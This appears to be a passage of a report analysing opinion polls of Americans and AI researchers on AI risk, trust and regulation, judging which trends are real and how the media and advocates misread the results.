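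Respondents then chose the type of body they would most trust to "manage and operate" advanced AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues interpret as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant to reject every option. Among people who chose a form of governance, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and private firms. The US government and private firms acting alone each had moderate support.

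The result bears on a puzzling 2018 finding that Americans' views on military investment against China hardly predicted their views on cooperating with it. In the RAND survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. Each additional point on that scale raised a person's odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership by only about 7%, judging from the published regression (e^(0.231 − 0.162) ≈ 1.07). So the same person does seem able to want America to win and accept international management. Concern about China leading was a stronger predictor of preferring national control, with each point raising the odds of choosing the US government by about 20%.

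*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of several countries in which more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 had also given the European Union one of their highest trust scores.

### Worry about catastrophe

Estimates of how many Americans fear an AI catastrophe range from more than four in five to very few. Most of the difference comes from what respondents were asked to do.

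| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2023 (voters) | Whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | 83% believed it could |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, October 2023 | Worry about losing control of AI systems that seek power | 63% fairly or very worried |
| Monmouth, January 2023 | Worry that AI could eventually threaten human existence | 55% worried |
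| AIPI, July 2023 (voters) | Concern about AI causing human extinction | 50% very or extremely concerned |
| GovAI, June 2018 | Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, one answer out of five | 12% "extremely bad" |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | The greatest threat to human existence, chosen from several | AI rarely chosen |

AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* leads with the top of the table, which measures whether people believe AI could cause a catastrophe, not whether they are concerned about it. Almost anyone who has read about accidents with machines could agree that it could. Asking people whether they are worried is a stronger test of concern, though it is easy to say yes when a pollster has just mentioned the end of humanity. Asking them to choose among threats is the strongest test, and few chose AI. Rethink Priorities also found that people worried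 about AI only a little in everyday life. That finding is more consistent with the 2018 ranking, which put AI near the bottom of 15 global risks, than the 2023 headlines are.

Of the later polls, only Monmouth's provides a comparison over time. The share of people who were worried rose 11 points, from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. Even if each poll had interviewed only 500 people, a change that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Stein-Perlman writes in a summary that 55% think AI "could eventually pose an existential threat", while AI Impacts lists 55% as worried and 44% as not worried. The second description is safer to repeat, since some of the people who were not worried may have thought the threat possible but remote.

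In the same Monmouth poll, 9% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm. Answers to that question had hardly changed since 2015, although worry about the worst case had grown.

Ordinary harms still rank above extinction when pollsters ask about both. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, 81% of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI being used to hack their personal data, compared with the 50% for extinction. A study led by Ross Gruetzemacher, which GovAI's overview summarises, asked 400 registered voters in October 2023 about the likelihood and impact of large-scale risks. The risks they thought most likely included information warfare, loss of privacy and cyber attacks, similar to the top concerns in GovAI's survey five years earlier, which were surveillance, manipulation, privacy and cyber attacks.

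The biggest difference from 2018 concerns jobs. When Americans rated GovAI's 13 problems one at a time, support for people who lose their jobs to automation ranked second from last in importance. According to the overview, when Americans later had to choose the most important of seven risks from advanced AI, rising unemployment was one of the two most popular answers, with 44%. The lists and years differ, but making people choose between risks separates their priorities better than GovAI's importance scale did.

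GovAI's question about autonomous weapons left it unclear whether people wanted a ban, but a later study offers some evidence. In the 2020 study by Morgan and colleagues, 72% of Americans thought it ethically permissible for the US military to use missiles that search for and destroy enemy targets by themselves if a human authorised the strike, compared with 17% if no human did. Most respondents apparently objected more to the lack of human authorisation than to the AI.

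### Later surveys of researchers

The most useful check on GovAI's 2019 survey of researchers is AI Impacts' late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those invited responded. About 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority, according to the trade news site DailyAI.

This helps explain the rise from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2019, which could have come from the later survey's broader definition of safety research. AI Impacts says it has used almost entirely identical questions in every wave. If the safety question is among them, a rise from 49% to about 70% under the old definition means that most of the change between 2016 and 2019 was probably real too. However, the newer sample came from six venues instead of two, so a change in who was invited may have contributed.

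It doesn't settle what the non-respondents thought. Researchers as a whole would be evenly split if about 46% of the non-respondents wanted more safety research, the same figure as in 2019, because slightly higher support among respondents offsets the lower response rate. AI Impacts presented the survey as being about progress in AI, which gave people with strong views on safety no obvious reason to answer more often than others. This is better evidence against non-response bias than any comparison of citation counts, though not proof. Response rates fell from 21.5% in 2016 to 17% in 2019, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, even though AI Impacts has experimented with payments to raise them.

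Some reports overstated the results of the 2023 survey. For example, Pillay (2024) wrote in *Time* magazine that AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but about three in ten respondents did not ask for more of it.

Researchers in the same survey gave higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe than those in GovAI's. Across four differently worded questions, the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similar, and between a third and a half of researchers gave more than 10%. In GovAI's 2019 survey, the median estimate of the chance that human-level machines would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect was 2%. The two surveys' questions and invited groups differ too much to conclude that estimates rose.

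Gruetzemacher's is one of the few later studies in which experts and the public answered the same questions. Its 120 AI researchers generally rated the large-scale risks as less likely and less damaging than the voters did. Researchers surveyed in 2019 had also given lower ratings than the public wherever the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. But the students surveyed by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues supported careful management of AI more strongly than the public did. Their response rate was 62%, far above that of any survey of conference authors, because their university offered them course credit for taking part. Researchers may see less danger in particular problems while agreeing that the technology as a whole needs care, but no survey has yet covered both questions with the same researchers.

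### Which changes are real

The table lists questions that pollsters asked at least twice in a similar form. "Real" means that the methods and wording were similar enough, and the difference large enough, to show that answers changed, though the cause may be unknown. "Doubtful" means that a difference in method, in the people asked or in the share with no opinion could explain much of the change. "No trend" means that the answers hardly moved or that the questions are too different to compare.

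| Question | Asked by | Earlier result | Later result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI requires careful management (US) | GovAI | 84% (2018) | 91% (2023) | Real |
| "Totally agree" with the same (US) | GovAI | 52% (2018) | 71% (2023) | Real |
| AI requires careful management (Europe) | Eurobarometer, then GovAI | 88% (2017) | 92% (2023) | Doubtful: different mode, countries and wording |
| More concerned than excited (US) | Pew | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) | Real |
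| AI products make me nervous (US) | Ipsos | 52% (2021) | 63% (2023) | Real |
| Worried about automation of own work (US) | YouGov | 23% (2021) | 33% (2024) | Real |
| AI needs regulation (US) | Gillespie and colleagues | 57% (2020) | 66% (2022) | Real |
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence (US) | Monmouth | 44% (2015) | 55% (2023) | Real |
| AI will do more good than harm (US) | Monmouth | Similar (2015) | 9% (2023) | No trend |
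| AI will mostly harm people (North America) | World Risk Poll | 47% (2019) | 34% (2021) | Doubtful: many more had no opinion |
| Support for an agency like the FDA (US) | Monmouth, then Rethink Priorities | 55% (January 2023) | 70% (April 2023) | No trend: different answer options |
| Companies trusted more than government (US) | GovAI, then Gillespie and colleagues | 15-point lead (2018) | Slight lead (2022) | Doubtful: different scales |
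| Safety research needs more priority (researchers) | AI Impacts | 49% (2016) | About 70% (2023) | Real among those who answered, though from more venues |
| Median chance of an extinction-level outcome (researchers) | GovAI, then AI Impacts | 2% (2019) | 5% or more (2023) | Doubtful: different questions |

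## How journalists, campaigners and policy authors used the findings

GovAI published the public survey in January 2019, and national media covered it within days. The centre's web page for Zhang and Dafoe's report lists stories in Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and MIT Technology Review. Most of the percentages in the coverage match the published results. The mistakes usually came from writers replacing the phrase that respondents had read with one that had a different meaning.

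### Careful management becomes regulation

MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don’t trust anyone to do it* says that Americans "overwhelmingly agree that it should be regulated". It bases this on the 82% who agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, a statement that does not mention laws or regulators. The article later says that more than eight in ten think AI and robotics "should be managed carefully", so an attentive reader could have noticed the change. Someone who saw only the headline would assume that Zhang and Dafoe had asked about regulation.

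An article on the news site MacSurfer also treated support for careful management as support for regulation. The writer named regulation as an area of "strong consensus" and quoted the statement about careful management as proof, but then pointed out that the statement didn't specify what form the management might take. The consensus could therefore include people who would leave the job to the companies.

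Zhang was more careful in *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation*, a policy brief for Brookings, the Washington think tank. Zhang begins with the overwhelming agreement that AI needs careful management, but then argues that the public "does not agree on the proper regulation of AI applications". One of the examples is facial recognition. In a Pew survey, 56% of American adults trusted the police to use it, but in a poll sponsored by the American Civil Liberties Union, 79% of Massachusetts voters wanted a moratorium on government use. People on both sides could still have agreed that AI needs careful management.

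Later evidence better supports MIT Technology Review's headline. The seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* included a plain question on whether AI "requires regulation", and people broadly agreed that it does. Their answers had no measurable link with their trust in government or in technology firms. So people may well want regulation without trusting whoever would write it, as the headline implied. But the survey took place in December 2025, so it can't show what Americans would have said about regulation in June 2018.

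The claim that Americans "don't trust anyone" to regulate AI is overstated, because 42% had confidence in technology companies to manage it and only 20% had none. In its announcement, the Future of Humanity Institute had claimed only that the average respondent did not have "a fair amount of confidence" in any organisation to develop AI. The highest averages were about halfway between that answer and "not too much".

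### Trust to build AI becomes trust to govern it

The headline of Bloomberg's *U.S. Military Trusted More Than Google, Facebook to Develop AI* is accurate. Confidence in the military to develop AI in the public's best interests was 49%, compared with 39% for Google and less than 20% for Facebook, and the ten-point lead over Google is nearly twice what chance would plausibly produce. The story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *US military trusted more than Google, Facebook to develop AI* (2019), is less exact. It says the question was about the ability to create AI "that wouldn't pose risks", which differs from acting in the public's best interests because a weapon can serve the public and still be dangerous. It also ranks the military first overall, although university researchers, at 50%, were effectively tied with it.

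Bloomberg suggested that the results might surprise many people in Silicon Valley, where thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven. That guess looks reasonable because the researchers in the later survey trusted the military far less than the public did.

In *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?*, an article in the education technology magazine Campus Technology, Dian Schaffhauser presents the survey's figures for developing AI as the figures for managing it. After reporting that most Americans want careful management, Schaffhauser asks who should do it and answers that university researchers and the military "came out on top", with 50% and 49%. Zhang and Dafoe's list of possible managers included neither group, and technology companies led it with 42%. A reader could wrongly conclude that half of Americans trust the military to manage AI.

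MacSurfer's article similarly used the 50% and 49% to answer who should place limits on AI development. Statista, a company that publishes statistics and charts, reported that Americans trusted university researchers most to "build and responsibly manage" AI. But MIT Technology Review separated the two questions, reporting that researchers and the military were the most trusted to develop AI, and that companies and non-profits were more trusted than government bodies to regulate it.

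GovAI's own wording made this mistake easy to make, because its executive summary merged the two questions into one ranking. In the conference paper, Zhang and Dafoe also wrote about trust in institutions "to develop and manage AI". A reporter had to read past these summaries to see that there were two questions with different lists of institutions.

### Opposition, jobs and extinction

Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) said that 41% support for developing AI "leaves a lot of other people opposing it". Only 22% of respondents were opposed, and the rest took no side or didn't know, but many readers would have taken the other 59% to be opponents. Axios then listed groups in which it said many people were opposed, including women, people on low wages and people without a college education. These groups supported AI less than others, but a person who doesn't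 support it may be neutral. Axios later called them "unsupportive" in the same paragraph, which is a better description.

Axios and MIT Technology Review both quoted Dafoe's warning about a political backlash against AI, and Axios raised the possibility of a "public revolt". These were predictions rather than findings, since Zhang and Dafoe had measured people's opinions without asking how they would act on them. Only 9% of respondents were strongly opposed.

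Kelsey Piper, who covered the report for Vox, also discussed it on the American radio programme Marketplace. *Will AI help humanity?* (Ryssdal, Purser and McHenry, 2019) is an edited transcript of the discussion. Piper described "a lot of skepticism" about whether current AI systems are helping and about what AI will look like in ten years. The survey questions don't quite match either claim. Respondents said whether they supported developing AI, not whether existing systems had helped, and the question about AI's effect on humanity concerned high-level machine intelligence in the long run.

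Piper also said that job losses were a concern that "a lot of the public mentioned", but respondents couldn't volunteer concerns. They rated the importance of items on a fixed list, and support for people who lose their jobs came second from last. The general impression was still fair, since about half of respondents disagreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, concluded from the same question that Americans don't expect labour market disruption to increase with time. That conclusion is more doubtful, because no respondent compared two periods.

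The figure most open to sensational treatment was the 12% of respondents who expected the worst outcome from high-level machine intelligence. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* gives their answer as "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Someone who expected mass poverty or a permanent dictatorship could have chosen it without expecting extinction. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of GovAI's report, paraphrases the answer as "extremely bad, leading to possible human extinction", which ties the bad outcome a little more closely to extinction.

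The text of the Bloomberg and MIT Technology Review stories doesn't mention the 12%. Statista mentioned it and came close to the misreading. It gave the answer almost correctly, as "very bad, possibly human extinction", but opened by stating that robots will one day take over.

Statista made a worse mistake with another question, reporting that Americans ranked "the AI apocalypse" as more catastrophic than a failure to address climate change. Respondents had rated the impact of "harmful consequences of AI", which could include harms such as unfair hiring programs and lost jobs. The average ratings for the two risks were also too close to rank one above the other.

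MIT Technology Review's subheading said the public thinks human-level AI "is likely to cause more harm than good". The wording closely follows a heading in GovAI's own chapter. More people did expect harm (34%) than benefit (27%), but about two-thirds did not say they expected harm. The average answer was −0.17 on a scale where −1 meant "on balance bad", which is much closer to neutral than to bad.

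### Policy papers, advocacy and research

Officials seem to have made little use of the surveys. In January 2019, the European Commission's AI Alliance site, an online forum about AI policy, carried a notice of the report that mostly quoted Zhang and Dafoe's caution that their findings were "more suggestive than conclusive" and should be interpreted carefully. Norbert Jastroch, a forum member, commented that the answers on trust showed a "remarkable level of uncertainty in the public", which people working on trusted AI in the EU should bear in mind, and asked for similar research in Europe. This was a sensible use of the data, since about one in five respondents had no opinion of the less familiar institutions, and Jastroch recognised that an American survey could not replace a European one.

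Neither the forum post nor the comment is Commission policy, however. Government or parliamentary papers that rely on either survey are hard to find, though some may exist. Timing may be part of the reason, since by its 2023 AI Safety Summit the British government could commission its own survey of nine countries and had little need for American answers from 2018.

Zhang's own brief for Brookings is probably the most substantial use of the findings in a policy paper. To show that careful management of AI has wide support, Zhang cites 84%, the correct figure for the version of the question about AI alone. Zhang also writes that Americans trust technology companies more than the federal government to manage AI. The data support this, and the figures come from the right question. Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google all fund Brookings, which discloses this and says that donations do not influence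 its findings.

Two other statements in the brief are less well supported. Zhang writes that explaining the risks of an arms race can reduce support for military AI, but doesn't give the size of the effect. If this refers to the experiment in the 2018 survey, the effect was small and uncertain. The brief also lists surveillance, fake content, cyber attacks and data privacy among the problems that Americans rated both most likely and most important, but fake content, which the survey called "digital manipulation", tied for eighth in importance.

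Groups concerned with the risks of advanced AI used the survey mainly as a source of information. AI Impacts lists it in a catalogue of polls and includes details that the press left out, such as the short explanation of AI that people read before saying whether they supported it. It also correctly describes respondents' trust in university researchers and the military as trust to develop AI. But it says that value alignment and critical AI systems failure "are not seen as priorities", although more than half of respondents called each of them very important. These problems ranked low only because people rated others slightly higher.

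The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, interviewed Zhang for its podcast in January 2019. Asked about Americans' trust in the military and universities, Zhang pointed out that the public also trusts them more than other institutions on other subjects. Zhang didn't claim that the survey justified any particular policy, but suggested that AI researchers could help increase public trust in AI by delivering an effective message. The suggestion came from earlier work on communicating the scientific consensus on climate change, and the GovAI survey didn't test it.

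In academic work, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues made the most practical use of the survey by adapting its definition of AI and some of its wording. The more recent *Expert Survey* (2025), in which researchers rated 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security, wrongly lists Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 work among the few published "expert surveys". Zhang and Dafoe surveyed the American public in 2018, and only 195 of the 2,000 respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering. The intended reference may have been the later survey of machine learning researchers. The mistake matters little because the citation supports only the claim that earlier surveys had covered general attitudes and had not ranked research topics.

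*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites GovAI's 2023 follow-up in a long list of polls, including several from Ipsos. Five years after the first survey, GovAI was one of many organisations producing such figures, so writers who wanted to show public concern no longer had to rely on its surveys.

The 2019 survey of researchers can also be misread by treating its respondents' views as those of the whole field, and its own team came close to doing this. In the preprint of May 2021, Zhang and colleagues first report that 68% of "our respondents" wanted more priority for safety, then in the next sentence describe that view as growing "in the research community". The respondents were the 284 people who answered the question, out of 3,030 invited authors, most of whom had published at one of two conferences. The *Time* article on AI Impacts' 2023 survey generalised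 much further, saying that AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research.

### The dispute over polls as grounds for policy

After ChatGPT's release, organisations that wanted stricter AI policy began to commission their own polls, and the results became part of the political argument. According to GovAI's overview, *What does the public think about AI*, public opinion matters because it bears on both what AI policy should be and what it will be. A large majority may deserve to be heard on democratic grounds and still have no influence if few of its members would change their vote over AI.

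One side in the dispute emphasises that surveys repeatedly find majorities. Elsey and Moss (2023) argued in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for Rethink Priorities, that support for a pause on some AI research is robust to different framings and surveys. They put support at 51%, while YouGov had found between 58% and 61% with its own versions of the question. Supporters were ahead every time, which is good evidence of the direction of opinion but weaker evidence of a mandate, because 51% is barely a majority and respondents give up nothing by answering a question about a pause.

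Organisations that do not campaign for a slowdown have also found large majorities in their polls. Public First, a polling and policy company, found that 71% of Americans worried about the use of AI-generated content to manipulate an election. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania described the concern about AI in its survey as "bipartisan". In its 2026 report, the University of Wisconsin–Madison likewise said AI was not a polarised issue, though it mentioned partisan differences. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that political ideology did not affect whether people wanted regulation. The University of South Carolina found sharper divisions in 2025, but it had asked about government intervention, which Americans also disagree about in many other areas.

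The other side objects that the results depend heavily on the wording. Two polls from 2023, both cited by the magazine Humanist Perspectives as evidence that the public thinks AI is developing too fast, illustrate this. In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, 49% said so. In the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) poll, 82% preferred to slow development down and 8% to speed it up. A choice between slower and faster is awkward for people who are content with the present pace, and some of them may choose "slower" as the safer answer.

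The 82% may also be a copying error. AIPI reported that 72% of respondents to its July 2023 poll wanted to slow AI down and that 82% distrusted technology executives to regulate themselves.

Sponsors choose which questions to ask as well as how to word them. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults with sections on the benefits, risks and governance of advanced AI. According to its description of the method, respondents answered by text message or through a panel, all were "randomly selected", and the margin of error was 2.2 points. As with GovAI's YouGov sample, that margin doesn't account for error from the make-up of the panel or the wording of the questions. These limits don't make the results wrong, but when a sponsor has a position on AI, readers have reason to check the wording and the sponsor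 has reason to publish it in full.

The Center for Data Innovation and Zhang and Dafoe also disagreed about how policymakers should respond to public opinion, and each group's view of AI determined which answers it thought needed correcting. The Center, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, found in its own survey that most Americans were not very optimistic about AI's benefits. It concluded that government and industry should educate the public and relieve its fears so that the United States could keep its lead. Zhang and Dafoe had also seen a case for educating the public, but because people might be underestimating the risks.

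Education might not have the effect the Center for Data Innovation hopes for. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. This is only a correlation, and people who already worry about AI may read more about it. But the finding counts against the idea that support for regulation comes mostly from ignorance.

The evidence that AI was a low priority is strongest for the early years. In 2018, AI was near the bottom of GovAI's list of 15 global risks, and more than a third of respondents took no side on whether to develop it. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that people worried little about AI in everyday life. These results fit the view that many people agree with a statement about AI in a poll, then think no more about it.

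By 2026 that view had become harder to hold, at least about AI's local and economic effects. Annenberg found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Nearly two-thirds of the opponents were strongly opposed, compared with only about two-fifths of the people who had opposed developing AI in the 2018 survey. The questions are very different, and someone can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without objecting to AI. Annenberg also found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI.

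Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a similar pattern in national politics that September. Much of the backlash had centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and within about a day politicians of both parties were expressing alarm. This shows that the risk of catastrophe had gained attention in Washington, but not that voters considered it a priority. The 13 problems in GovAI's questionnaires didn't include power bills or data centres, so the surveys could not have measured concern about either.

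Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 call for caution also applies to the later polls. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from GovAI and elsewhere, describes public opinion on AI as "dynamic", though more concerned than optimistic overall in the United States and Britain. A politician can reasonably conclude from the polls that most Americans would accept more oversight of AI, but they are much weaker evidence that voters demand a particular bill or a pause.

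Annenberg concluded that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could gain by convincing people it has the right approach. If so, many people are worried about AI but don't yet favour a particular policy. Neither Annenberg's figures on data centres and jobs nor the alarm in Washington shows how voters would rank AI against inflation or health care. To find out, a pollster would have to ask people, before mentioning AI, which issues will decide their vote.
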